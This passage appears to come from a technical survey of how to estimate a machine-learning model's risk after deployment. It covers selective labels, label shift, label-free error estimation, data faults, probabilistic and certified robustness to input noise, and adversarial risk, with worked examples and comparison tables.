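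Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine this weighting with a second model that predicts the loss from a patient's characteristics. They average the predicted losses over the new hospital's patients, then correct this average using the weighted prediction errors on tested patients at the old hospital. This approach, called double machine learning, reduces bias because the errors in the weights and in the predicted losses multiply. If the weights are off by 10% and the predicted losses by 0.02, the remaining bias is roughly 0.002.

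The method requires four assumptions:

- Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the decision to test is unrelated to the outcome.
- The relation between those characteristics and the outcome is the same at both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient has some chance of being tested.
- No kind of patient is vastly more common at the new hospital than at the old one.

Ulichney and Coston tried the method on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. They trained a model on one hospital with a typical mix of patients and estimated its risk at three others whose patients differed in age or ethnicity. The first experiment used real patients but simulated which of them were tested and what their outcomes were, so the true risk was known. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals, while a method that corrected only for covariate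 shift overestimated the risk at each. At two hospitals, one of the simpler methods had about the same root mean squared error, which reflects random variation as well as bias. The results for the third were too uncertain to rank the methods.

The second experiment used real laboratory results, such as raised troponin, a sign of heart damage. For two of the four outcomes, the uncorrected error was well below the new estimate at one or more hospitals. Nobody knows the outcomes of the untested patients, so the experiment shows that the choice of method can change the estimate, but not which estimate is right.

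In further simulations, every method became biased when an unrecorded factor affected both testing and outcome. This is a realistic problem in medicine, where a doctor may order a troponin test because a patient looks grey but not record that reason.

### Correcting for label shift with a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix lists how often a model gives each answer for each correct label. Under label shift these rates stay the same, so the developers can work out how common each label has become. With two classes, let π be the new share of sick patients, s the share of sick patients whom the model detects, and a its false alarm rate among healthy ones. The share of positive answers is then sπ + a(1 − π), and solving for π gives

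$$\pi = \frac{\text{share of positive answers} - a}{s - a}.$$

In an example from Lipton and colleagues, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia in August, and the model predicts pneumonia for about that share. In January it predicts pneumonia for 5%. They suspect that the true share is higher, and it can be calculated with the formula if the model's error rates are known. Suppose the model detects 60% of cases and has a false alarm rate of 0.04%. Then the true share in January is 8.3%, and the model's error rate has risen from 0.08% to about 3.4% because the disease is more common and the model still misses 40% of cases.

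With more than two classes, the formula becomes a system of linear equations, which has no unique solution if the model cannot distinguish two of the classes. If the model can barely distinguish them, small measurement errors cause large errors in the estimate. In the two-class case, for example, if s is 60% and a is 50%, misjudging the share of positive answers by one percentage point shifts π by ten percentage points. The correction also fails if a new X-ray machine changes how pneumonia looks, or if a disease appears that was absent from the labelled data.

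*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares this approach with maximum likelihood, which uses the model's probabilities instead of its final answers. Maximum likelihood starts with a guess for the new prevalence, adjusts every patient's probability to that guess, takes the average as the next guess and repeats. For example, if the prevalence was 10% and the guess is 20%, a patient's probability of 30% becomes 49%. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, report that maximum likelihood works better than the confusion matrix if developers first calibrate the model, so that among patients with a predicted probability of 30%, 30% are in fact sick. Their own method needs a weaker form of calibration and updates the prevalence one case at a time, starting with the most confident predictions. It beat maximum likelihood on handwritten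 digits and small photographs with artificial label shift.

*Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) also uses the two-class formula, to correct the share of images that a detector flags as unfamiliar. It combines the corrected share with the model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate overall accuracy, then assigns a cost to each outcome to estimate risk. On five datasets the accuracy estimates were typically off by 0.01 to 0.1. The accuracy on unfamiliar images has to come from labelled examples, so the estimate can be badly wrong for a kind of shift that those examples don't include.

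### Confidence, agreement and a second opinion

Most classifiers give a confidence score with each answer. Average thresholded confidence, a method from Garg and colleagues, estimates the error rate from these scores. If a model is wrong on 8% of the old labelled cases, they pick the threshold that 8% of its scores on those cases fall below. If 20% of its scores on new inputs fall below that threshold, the estimated error rate is 20%. In their tests on image and text data, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. The method fails when the model gives high scores to wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs.

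Another approach is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and measure how often they disagree. Suppose 80% of such networks diagnose pneumonia in a certain patient. Two networks chosen at random then disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If patients like this one have pneumonia 80% of the time, a randomly chosen network is also wrong with probability 32%, so the disagreement rate equals the error rate. This equality depends on the networks' votes being calibrated on the new inputs. If all the networks have learned the same wrong rule, they never disagree, and the estimated error rate is zero.

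In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's error rate with the help of CLIP, a general model that compares pictures with written descriptions. They first rescale CLIP's scores so that its confidence is similar to the tested model's. They then average the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one, and measure how closely the tested model matches that average. They convert this measure into an error rate using a threshold fitted on old labelled pictures.

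The table shows the average difference between estimated and true error rates, in percentage points:

| Method | All 18 test sets | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 2.0 | 14.2 |
| Agreement between networks | 14.9 | 25.1 | 8.6 |
| Confidence threshold | 8.5 | 10.3 | 14.1 |
| Fusion with CLIP | 6.5 | 12.4 | 3.2 |

Fusion had the lowest average error but was the best method on only 6 of the 18 test sets. On handwritten digits, averaging the model's confidence was far better. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's output with random numbers, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, which means that much of the method's performance does not come from CLIP's knowledge. With SigLIP, a similar general model, the error was 5.7 or 7.3 points depending on how they rescaled the scores. That 1.6-point difference is larger than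 the 0.2 points between fusion with CLIP and the next-best method, and a developer without labels could not tell which rescaling to use.

Just forty randomly chosen labelled pictures would give an estimate with an average error of at most about 6.3 percentage points, whatever the shift. I would therefore use these label-free methods to detect a change and to decide when to pay for labels. They are far too imprecise to check a limit such as the delivery robot's miss rate of 0.37%.

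### Models with equal test scores

Two models can have the same test score but very different risks in use. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues, following D'Amour and colleagues (2020), attribute this to underspecification, meaning that a finite training set is compatible with many models that do equally well on similar data but have learned different patterns. They cite a 2018 study in which a pneumonia-detection network had learned to associate the disease with hospital-specific watermarks on the X-rays. In another study, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied mainly on markings on the skin.

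Suppose one network detects pneumonia from the lungs in an X-ray, and another detects it from a mark that hospital A prints on X-rays from its pneumonia ward. Both are 95% accurate at hospital A, and testing them on more X-rays from there would not distinguish them. Hospital B prints no such mark, so the second network classifies every patient there as free of pneumonia. If 5% of those patients have the disease, the network misses every case but is still 95% accurate.

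Unlabelled X-rays from hospital B would at least show that the two networks disagree. To compare their risks, the hospital only has to label the X-rays on which they disagree, because their losses are equal on all the others. To estimate the risk of either network, it needs labels for a random sample of all patients.

In medicine, external validation means evaluating a model on labelled patients from a hospital that took no part in its development. With 200 randomly chosen patients and an error rate of 12%, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points. The hospital would have to test all 200, including patients no doctor would have sent for a test, to avoid the problem of selective labels. Ulichney and Coston's estimates from real laboratory results cannot replace this testing, because they still depend on assumptions about the untested patients.

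### Changed people or broken data

All the methods so far assume that the recorded input describes the patient or customer correctly. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the model's inputs. In the definition of deployment risk, a population change alters the distribution of inputs and labels, while a data fault alters the noise transformation that turns the true input into the recorded one.

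Their main example is a music service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening time falls, people may be listening less, or the software may have failed to match some users with their listening records and filled in zeros.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the cause matters. Suppose 80% of users were active, of whom 5% left, and 20% were inactive, of whom 50% left. A model that predicts that all inactive users will leave and all active users will stay has an error rate of 14%. Now suppose 60% of users are recorded as inactive. If their behaviour really changed and the old rates of leaving still apply, the error rate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 50% = 32%. If instead a fault has set half of all listening times to zero, 40% of users are active but recorded as inactive, and the model is wrong about 95% of them. The error rate is then 50%, and repairing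 the fault would bring it back to 14%.

Leest and colleagues compared two existing estimators on real data from such a service. One was density-ratio weighting. The other, based on optimal transport, matches each new record with a similar old one and borrows its label, which makes sense if a fault has changed the records but not the people. The table shows the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

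| What changed | Assume the old score | Density-ratio weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More users with little activity | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Listening data set to zero for half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator worked well for the change it was designed for. When both changes occurred, assuming that nothing had changed was better than using either of them.

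Their own method reconstructs what the old labelled records would have looked like if today's people had passed through today's faulty software:

1. Use technical records, such as failed matches, the age of stored data and software versions, to find out which processing steps have changed.
2. Reproduce those faults in the old data. If 60% of ages are now missing, for example, delete the same share of old ages and fill the gaps as the live system does.
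3. Estimate the change in population using only features that the faults have not affected, and weight the old records accordingly.
4. Run the model on the altered records and compare its answers with the known labels.

To estimate the benefit of a repair, the developers rerun the test without that fault and change nothing else. Step 3 requires that people with the same values of the unaffected features are otherwise alike in the old and new populations. If the listening data are out of date, for example, weighting by age and country will not show that people of the same age and country now listen less.

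The team tested the method on twelve public benchmark datasets and on data about subscriptions, trip durations and loan defaults. The populations in these data already differed between the old and new samples, and the team added faults whose effects they could measure. The following errors, in percentage points of accuracy, are for missing data:

| Data | Assume the old score | Density-ratio weighting | Optimal transport | Both changes reproduced |
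|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve benchmark datasets | 3.38 | 2.55 | 5.79 | 1.70 |
| Subscriptions | 13.45 | 4.87 | 6.27 | 2.95 |
| Loan defaults | 6.71 | 1.80 | 1.61 | 1.46 |

Reproducing both changes usually worked best, though not for every score. For the F1 score on loan defaults with missing data, the estimate was off by 3.39 points, compared with 2.90 points when assuming the old score still held. When four faults occurred together and the developers knew about only some of them, the estimates improved with each fault they identified.

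The method also helped with choosing repairs. Including the population change made the estimated gain from a repair more accurate, on average, for every dataset, type of fault and score. The subscription model was tested in a simulated twelve-week run with five faults and a 37-day delay in receiving labels. In week 6, the software failed to find the user profile for a large share of customers, but repairing this would have helped little, while correcting a faulty table of payment types would have helped most. In week 9, the best repair was to correct the currency units, but a test that ignored the population change wrongly indicated that this would make the model slightly worse.

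In week 8 the method missed a sharp fall in performance. The share of customers who left had nearly doubled since the week before. The team did not establish why, and neither the known faults nor the unaffected features accounted for the increase. As in the cough example, the method is limited because old labels are a poor guide to new ones when the relation between inputs and labels changes.

The other results also come from favourable conditions. The faults were artificial, and in the main experiments the developers knew which ones had occurred. Real systems can have long chains of processing steps in which one fault causes others. All the data were in tables, where imitating a fault can be as simple as emptying a column. For the delivery robot, a rainier season changes the population, while water on the lens is a fault. The company could weight its old labelled frames by the weather and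 add artificial drops to the same share of them as have real drops in current use, but the result would depend on how closely the artificial drops resembled real ones.

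## Random input noise and the choice of its distribution

To add artificial drops to old frames, developers must decide how large the drops are, where they land and how often they occur. These choices define the noise distribution, which determines the inner average in the definition of deployment risk. Developers seldom have measurements of this distribution. Many studies use Gaussian noise, whose values follow a bell curve, or uniform noise, whose values are equally likely anywhere in a fixed range.

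### Robustness as a probability

Formal verification tries to prove that no allowed perturbation makes a network fail. It gives a yes-or-no answer, and for large networks the proof usually takes too much computation. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) proposed estimating the probability of failure instead. They argue that a network for recognising objects in a car's path will almost certainly fail sometimes, and that its manufacturer still needs to know whether the failures are rare enough.

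Their definition needs a rule that decides whether an output is a failure, and a distribution of inputs, which they call the input model. One of their examples is a network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from other aircraft, where a failure is advice that leads to a collision. For a classifier, the input model can be a picture x plus random noise δ. The probabilistic robustness of the model f on this picture is then the probability that its answer is the correct label y:

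$$\mathrm{PR}(x,y) = \mathbb{P}_{\delta \sim \mathbb{P}_x}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big).$$

When the loss is 0 or 1, the inner average of deployment risk is 1 − PR(x, y). Developers can estimate it by sampling the noise and counting errors, although very rare failures require methods such as multilevel splitting.

Other papers use the term "probabilistic robustness" for different quantities. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, call a network probabilistically robust if it is robust on at least a stated share of inputs, so the probability is over inputs. A third definition is the share of pictures on which noise causes errors less often than some tolerance, such as 1%. Suppose noise makes one network err 2% of the time on every picture, and makes another err every time on 2% of pictures and never on the rest. Both have an average robustness of 98%, but under the third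 definition, with a tolerance of 1%, the first network scores 0% and the second 98%. Their deployment risk is the same if all errors are equally serious.

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, criticise the tolerance version because someone has to justify the tolerance, and because checking it by sampling adds a second arbitrary number, the confidence level. The average doesn't require a tolerance, but it still needs a confidence interval.

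### Noise that depends on the picture

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives two examples of noise that depends on the picture: camera noise increases in dark regions, and motion blur depends on an object's speed. Constant vibration and temperature drift, by contrast, affect all pictures alike. As with wet streets and wet lenses, treating dependent noise as independent underestimates the risk if strong noise occurs mainly in dark frames and the detector does worst when a frame is both dark and noisy.

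Most studies also limit the size of the noise. Under a limit of 16/255, no colour value may change by more than 16 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This suits additive noise but excludes many ordinary changes. Rotating a picture by a few degrees can change the values along a sharp edge by 100 steps or more, though a person would barely notice the rotation. Brightening the whole picture by 20 steps also exceeds the limit.

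For rotations and colour shifts, it is easier to draw the transformation's parameters at random than to draw a change to every colour value. A rotation has only one parameter, the angle, so the company can record how far the robot's camera tilts on real drives and sample from those records. The company could never record a full distribution over an image's colour values, because even a tiny CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 of them.

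### One network, three scores

Wang and colleagues tested ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Its score was 97.21% under uniform noise, 76.29% under a distribution they trained to cause errors, and 0% under AutoAttack, a standard set of algorithms that compute a damaging perturbation for each picture.

These scores leave out the network's errors on clean pictures, where its accuracy was 87.72%. To get the total error rate, multiply each score by the clean accuracy and subtract the result from 100%. The error rate is then about 15% under uniform noise, 33% under the learned noise and 100% under attack. The same calculation for all four networks in the study gives these error rates:

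| Network | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Learned noise | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 14.7% | 16.4% | 33.1% | 100% |
| ResNet50 | 13.8% | 16.1% | 21.2% | 100% |
| VGG16 | 13.8% | 17.8% | 31.2% | 100% |
| WRN50 | 12.3% | 14.2% | 25.9% | 100% |

The assumed noise distribution can change both the estimated risk and which model a company should pick. WRN50 is best under uniform or Gaussian noise, while ResNet50 is best under the learned noise. The distribution matters less when the noise is weak. With a budget of 4/255, ResNet18 scored 99.71% under uniform noise and 96.77% under learned noise.

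The order of the three scores follows from their definitions. The score that Wang and colleagues want to estimate, which they call non-parametric probabilistic robustness, is the lowest probabilistic robustness that any distribution in an allowed set produces:

$$\mathrm{NPPR}(x,y) = \inf_{\omega \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{P}_{\delta \sim \omega}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big).$$

Here 𝒫 is the set of allowed distributions, all within the budget. If uniform noise is in 𝒫, the lowest score over 𝒫 cannot exceed the score under uniform noise. It also cannot fall below the score under a perfect attack, because when such an attack fails, no allowed perturbation causes an error, so random noise cannot either.

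A weak attack can still give a higher score than learned noise. ResNet18 scored 87% under a one-step attack because the attack missed many perturbations that exist.

If the set contains every distribution within the budget, it includes one that always produces the most damaging perturbation, so the lowest score equals the score under a perfect attack. The new measure can therefore differ from adversarial robustness only if someone restricts the set. That restriction is an assumption about which distributions to allow, although Wang and colleagues present the measure as a way to avoid assuming a noise distribution.

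### Learning unfavourable noise

Wang and colleagues restrict the set to Gaussian mixtures. To draw from a mixture, one first picks one of several bell curves at random and then draws from that curve. The search for a damaging mixture works as follows:

1. Freeze the classifier and keep only the training pictures that it classifies correctly.
2. Train a small second network that outputs the weight, centre and spread of each bell curve. These may depend on the picture, its correct label, both or neither.
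3. Draw noise from the mixture as a short list of numbers, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the picture, and limit it to the budget.
4. Run the classifier on the noisy picture and calculate how far the score of the correct class is above the best wrong one.
5. Adjust the second network to reduce this margin, and repeat for 50 passes through the training pictures.
6. Fix the learned distribution, draw noise for new test pictures, and count the correct answers.

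The third step keeps the search manageable, since describing how all pairs of colour values vary together would take millions of numbers per picture. Choosing one bell curve is a discontinuous step that ordinary training methods cannot handle, so the researchers train with a smooth blend of the curves instead.

The last step is an ordinary Monte Carlo estimate on fresh images. It gives a fair score for the distribution that the search found, but no evidence that this distribution is the most damaging one.

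### Is the estimate conservative?

Wang and colleagues describe their score as conservative, meaning that it should be a lower bound on the model's robustness, and their results can be used to check this. In theory, letting the noise depend on the picture can lower the minimum but never raise it. Suppose one noise pattern causes an error only on picture A and another only on picture B. A single distribution for both pictures causes errors at most half the time, while noise that depends on the picture can cause an error every time.

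The reported scores for ResNet18, with seven bell curves, do not follow this rule:

| What the noise could depend on | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.25% |
| The correct label | 64.88% |
| The picture | 84.17% |
| The picture and the label | 76.27% |

Noise that may depend on the picture includes noise that doesn't, so the search over picture-dependent noise should have reached 73.25% or lower. Likewise, the search over noise that may depend on both the picture and the label should have reached 64.88% or lower. Neither did, so neither found the minimum. The paper nevertheless concludes that stronger dependence consistently lowers the score. Its headline figure of 76.29% comes from the setting with both, although the simpler label-dependent search found noise that raises the total error rate to 43%.

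Two further experiments produced lower scores. On a small subset of CIFAR-10, extending the search from 100 to 500 passes reduced the score from 50% to 34% with one bell curve, and from 39% to 25% with three. When the team searched directly over full-size pictures instead of enlarging a short list of numbers, the score fell to 36.92%, a total error rate of 68%. They left this version out of the main results because it was unstable, took a lot of computation and was unsuitable for large pictures.

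According to an appendix, using a mixture of a limited number of bell curves makes the estimate less conservative than the ideal measure. The appendix bounds the gap by how badly such mixtures can approximate the allowed distributions. If those include noise that always produces the same exact perturbation, the bound is 100 percentage points, which is useless. The bound also doesn't cover the error from stopping the search early. The reported score is best read as an upper limit on the minimum, because some allowed noise is at least this harmful and other allowed noise may be much worse.

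Noise outside the budget can also reduce accuracy more than the learned noise does. At its mildest setting, artificial motion blur reduced ResNet18's accuracy to 73.65% of its clean accuracy, below the "conservative" 76.29% for the learned noise. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of slightly larger images, the figures were 33.78% for blur and 53.20% for the learned noise.

The score can also be far too pessimistic as a forecast. The search learns from pictures and the classifier's outputs, not from recordings of real camera noise, and a real camera doesn't adapt its noise to make a classifier fail. The 33% error rate is therefore a stress-test result. It would be more relevant to deployment if the allowed set came from measurements, such as the range of noise strengths that the robot's camera produces between noon and dusk.

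### From errors in noise to the nearest error

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) shows that a flat decision boundary is enough to produce a gap like the one between 97% under random noise and 0% under attack. Such a gap therefore does not imply that neural networks have oddly shaped decision boundaries.

Suppose the boundary is a flat surface at distance d from a picture, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every colour value. Let u be the direction that leads straight to the boundary. The noise causes an error only if it moves the picture by more than d in that direction. Its movement along any single direction also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many colour values there are. The error rate μ is therefore

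$$\mu = \mathbb{P}(u\cdot\delta > d) = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. If σ is 0.1 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, the nearest error is 0.23 away.

The noise is much longer than the distance to the nearest error. With n colour values, its typical length is σ√n, because the squares of all the small changes add up. This is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, and about 39 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528. On the larger picture, a 1% error rate under this noise implies an error at a distance about 170 times shorter than the noise. Random noise rarely reaches that error because almost all of its length is in directions that don't lead towards the boundary.

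The same geometry applies to uniform noise with a budget for each colour value. If every value matters equally, an attacker with a budget of 16/255 can move a CIFAR-10 picture a distance of 3.5 towards a flat boundary by changing each value in the harmful direction. Uniform noise with the same budget moves the picture randomly towards or away from the boundary, with a standard deviation of 0.036, which is 96 times smaller.

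Reducing the error rate in noise moves the boundary surprisingly little. At σ = 0.1, reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million increases the distance to the boundary from 0.23 to 0.48. Increasing the distance from 0.23 to 0.33 reduces the error rate from 1% to about 0.05%.

Real decision boundaries are curved, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several image networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used an attack to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to the error they found was close to the formula's prediction. A network trained on adversarial pictures deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

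The formula's prediction can be poor for a single image. In one ImageNet example, noise with σ = 0.08 made the network label the image "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack targeting that label found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. A prediction based on how often one wrong label occurs can therefore miss a much closer error with a different label.

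If a network makes errors on pictures with Gaussian noise at a rate μ below one half, then at least half of all the noisy pictures lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. Errors are farthest away when the boundary is flat. This theorem limits distances from the noisy pictures, not from the clean one. Its converse is false, because a network can make almost no errors in noise and still have a thin region of errors right next to a picture.

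### Turning noise samples into a certificate

Randomized smoothing uses noise to rule out such nearby errors, but it does so by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to a picture many times, runs the original classifier on every copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the picture without changing that answer. If the most common answer has probability at least $p_A$ and every other answer has probability at most $p_B$, the safe radius is

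$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

With two classes, this simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the formula for a flat boundary. The formulas match because, of all classifiers that answer "person" with probability $p_A$ around the original picture, the easiest to attack has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's movement. For that classifier, moving the picture by a distance r reduces the probability of "person" to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For every other classifier with the same $p_A$, the probability is at least as high, so the proof needs no assumptions about the network.

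Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling:

1. Run the classifier on a small first sample of noisy copies and note the most common answer.
2. Draw a large second sample and count how often that answer occurs.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound for its probability.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, put it into the two-class formula. Otherwise, give no certificate.

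Suppose σ is 0.5 and the model labels 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies of a picture "person". The lower bound on the probability of that label, at 99.9% confidence, is about 98.7%, and the radius is 1.1. If the model labels all 10,000 copies "person", the radius is 1.6. With 100,000 copies, all labeled "person", the radius is still only 1.9, so large radii require more noise, which also makes the pictures harder to classify.

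On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, using a noise level that gave 67% accuracy without any attack. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, using a noise level that gave 44% accuracy without any attack. A radius of 1 allows changing a single pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

Later versions remove much of the noise with an image-generating network before classifying. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) combined this step with a classifier that was 88.6% accurate on clean ImageNet pictures. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues tested that combination on 250 pictures in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) and measured an accuracy of 69.6% with σ = 1 and 46.8% with σ = 2. Their method raised the second figure to at most 48.0%, a gain well within the sampling error for 250 pictures.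 They write that smoothing can still certify only against small attacks and reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Certification is slow as well. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* used 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet picture and 100,000 per CIFAR-10 picture. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up from calculating part of the noise's effect instead of sampling it. That helps with testing, but a robot that processes several frames a second still could not certify each one. *LipNeXt* (2026) also objects that a certificate from sampling can be wrong, usually with a probability below 0.1%, and considers this unacceptable where a guarantee must be absolute.

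No perturbation within the certified radius changes the smoothed classifier's answer, so the noise distribution doesn't matter there. Ordinary camera noise is usually far outside that radius. On a 224 by 224 picture, even noise with σ = 0.01 has a typical length of 3.9, more than the largest radius Cohen and colleagues report. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) notes that researchers have also extended smoothing to rotations and shifts. For random noise, though, it is simpler to test the smoothed classifier on noisy pictures, like any other model.

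### Which training methods reduce errors in noise

The flat-boundary formula suggests that adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images, should also help against random noise, because moving the boundary slightly farther from an input makes errors under noise much rarer. Training on random noise should help less against attacks. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 229 models, covering ten network designs and seven image datasets. Adversarial training usually gave the highest probabilistic robustness. Training on random noise also raised it, but left the models with almost no resistance to strong attacks.

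A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise scored 99.12% under uniform noise with a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255, while one trained with standard adversarial training scored 99.63%. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 0% for the noise-trained network and 46% for the adversarially trained one. Schwerdtner and colleagues had found that both kinds of training helped about equally against random and adversarial noise. Weaker attacks may explain part of the difference, since in PRBench a network trained on the worst of several random perturbations classified 42% of images correctly under a ten-step attack but almost none under AutoAttack.

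Zhang and colleagues suggest, cautiously, that there may be little practical need for separate methods that target random noise. But their robustness scores cover only pictures that the network classifies correctly without noise, and adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. The next table combines both figures into total error rates under uniform noise, counting pictures that were wrong without noise as still wrong:

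| Training method | Clean accuracy | Error, budget 0.03 | Error, budget 0.08 | Error, budget 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 7.4% | 27.7% | 55.4% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 6.7% | 14.4% | 33.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.32% | 7.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |
| Standard adversarial | 83.83% | 16.5% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| KL-PGD (adversarial variant) | 87.55% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| AT-PR (hybrid) | 86.35% | 13.9% | 15.3% | 17.6% |

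Under weak noise, standard adversarial training more than doubles the error rate of ordinary training because the network makes many more mistakes on clean images. Its robustness score is higher and does not reflect this increase. Training on Gaussian noise has the lowest error rate under medium noise, even though the test noise is uniform, and the adversarial variant KL-PGD has the lowest under the strongest noise. Standard adversarial training also took about ten times as long as training on uniform noise. The hybrid method, which looks for attacks surrounded by many other errors, took more than fifty times as long as training on uniform noise.

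Results on the training images would have overstated robustness, especially for adversarial training. With a budget of 0.03, its robustness score was 11.4 percentage points higher on the training images than on the test images. The gap for training on uniform noise was 4.8 points.

The choice of training method therefore depends on how often each level of noise occurs. If 90% of pictures have a noise budget of 0.03 and the rest have a budget of 0.12, the total error rate is 8.5% after training on Gaussian noise, 9.4% after training on uniform noise and 13.2% after training with KL-PGD. Attackers would have to alter about 8% of all pictures before KL-PGD had a lower error rate than training on uniform noise, assuming every error counts equally.

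## Attackers, tails and worst cases

Nobody can look up the share of pictures that attackers will alter, as they could look up how often a town has fog, because attackers choose whether to attack and may study the model first. One way to avoid guessing the share is to assume that an attacker alters every picture in the most harmful way.

### The worst allowed perturbation

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, study the quantity now known as adversarial risk:

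$$\rho_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(f(x+\delta), y)\Big].$$

S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. Mądry and colleagues allowed any change up to a fixed size in each colour value, as a rough stand-in for changes people would not notice. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, adversarial risk is the share of inputs on which at least one allowed perturbation causes an error.

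Adversarial risk is the special case of the double integral in which the noise distribution puts all its probability on the most harmful allowed perturbation. That perturbation depends on the model, so the robot company has to search for it again after each retraining. The company can, however, record the fog on its streets once and use the records to test every later detector.

An adversarial risk near zero guarantees that almost no allowed perturbation fools the model, however common attacks are. A high value is less informative. Under AutoAttack, all four networks in the earlier comparison of noise distributions had a 100% error rate, so adversarial risk could not rank them.

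Developers can't be sure of finding the maximum loss for a large network, so they run attack algorithms and record the highest loss they find, which gives a lower bound on adversarial risk. Mądry and colleagues ran such a search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence that similar methods would rarely find a much higher loss, but acknowledged that isolated worse perturbations could exist. Adversarial risk also depends on what the attacker knows. Their CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate against an attacker with full access to it and more than 64% accurate against attacks computed without access.

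### Attacks as a share of inputs

Suppose that attackers alter 0.1% of the robot's frames in the dry town, and that 80% of the altered frames lead to a missed person. The miss rate on the other frames stays at 0.37%. The risk is then 0.999 × 0.37% + 0.001 × 80%, or about 0.45%. If news of the attack's success spreads and the share of altered frames rises to 5%, the risk rises to 4.35%, nearly ten times as high, although the detector and the streets are the same.

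Terrorism analysts similarly estimate risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the harm it does. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) criticises this formula for ignoring correlations between the three factors, such as the one between success and frequency in the robot example. Cox also objects to assigning probabilities directly to the actions of intelligent opponents without modelling how they pursue their goals.

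In *A Modified Drake Equation for Assessing Adversarial Risk to Machine Learning Models*, Kalin, Noever and colleagues (2021) estimated the number of successful attacks on a model by multiplying seven factors, including the number of authors and the years since release. The language model T5 scored 14.4 and GPT-3 scored 5.8, but neither score used a count of real attacks, and doubling the number of authors would double the score. Kalin and colleagues offer the formula as a heuristic and ask how the factors would change if builders and attackers changed their behaviour.

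Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how an estimate can change the behaviour it predicts. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defenders will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. He chooses the third, so any ranking the experts produce is wrong. Another attacker always tries whatever the defenders consider most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking would turn out to be right.

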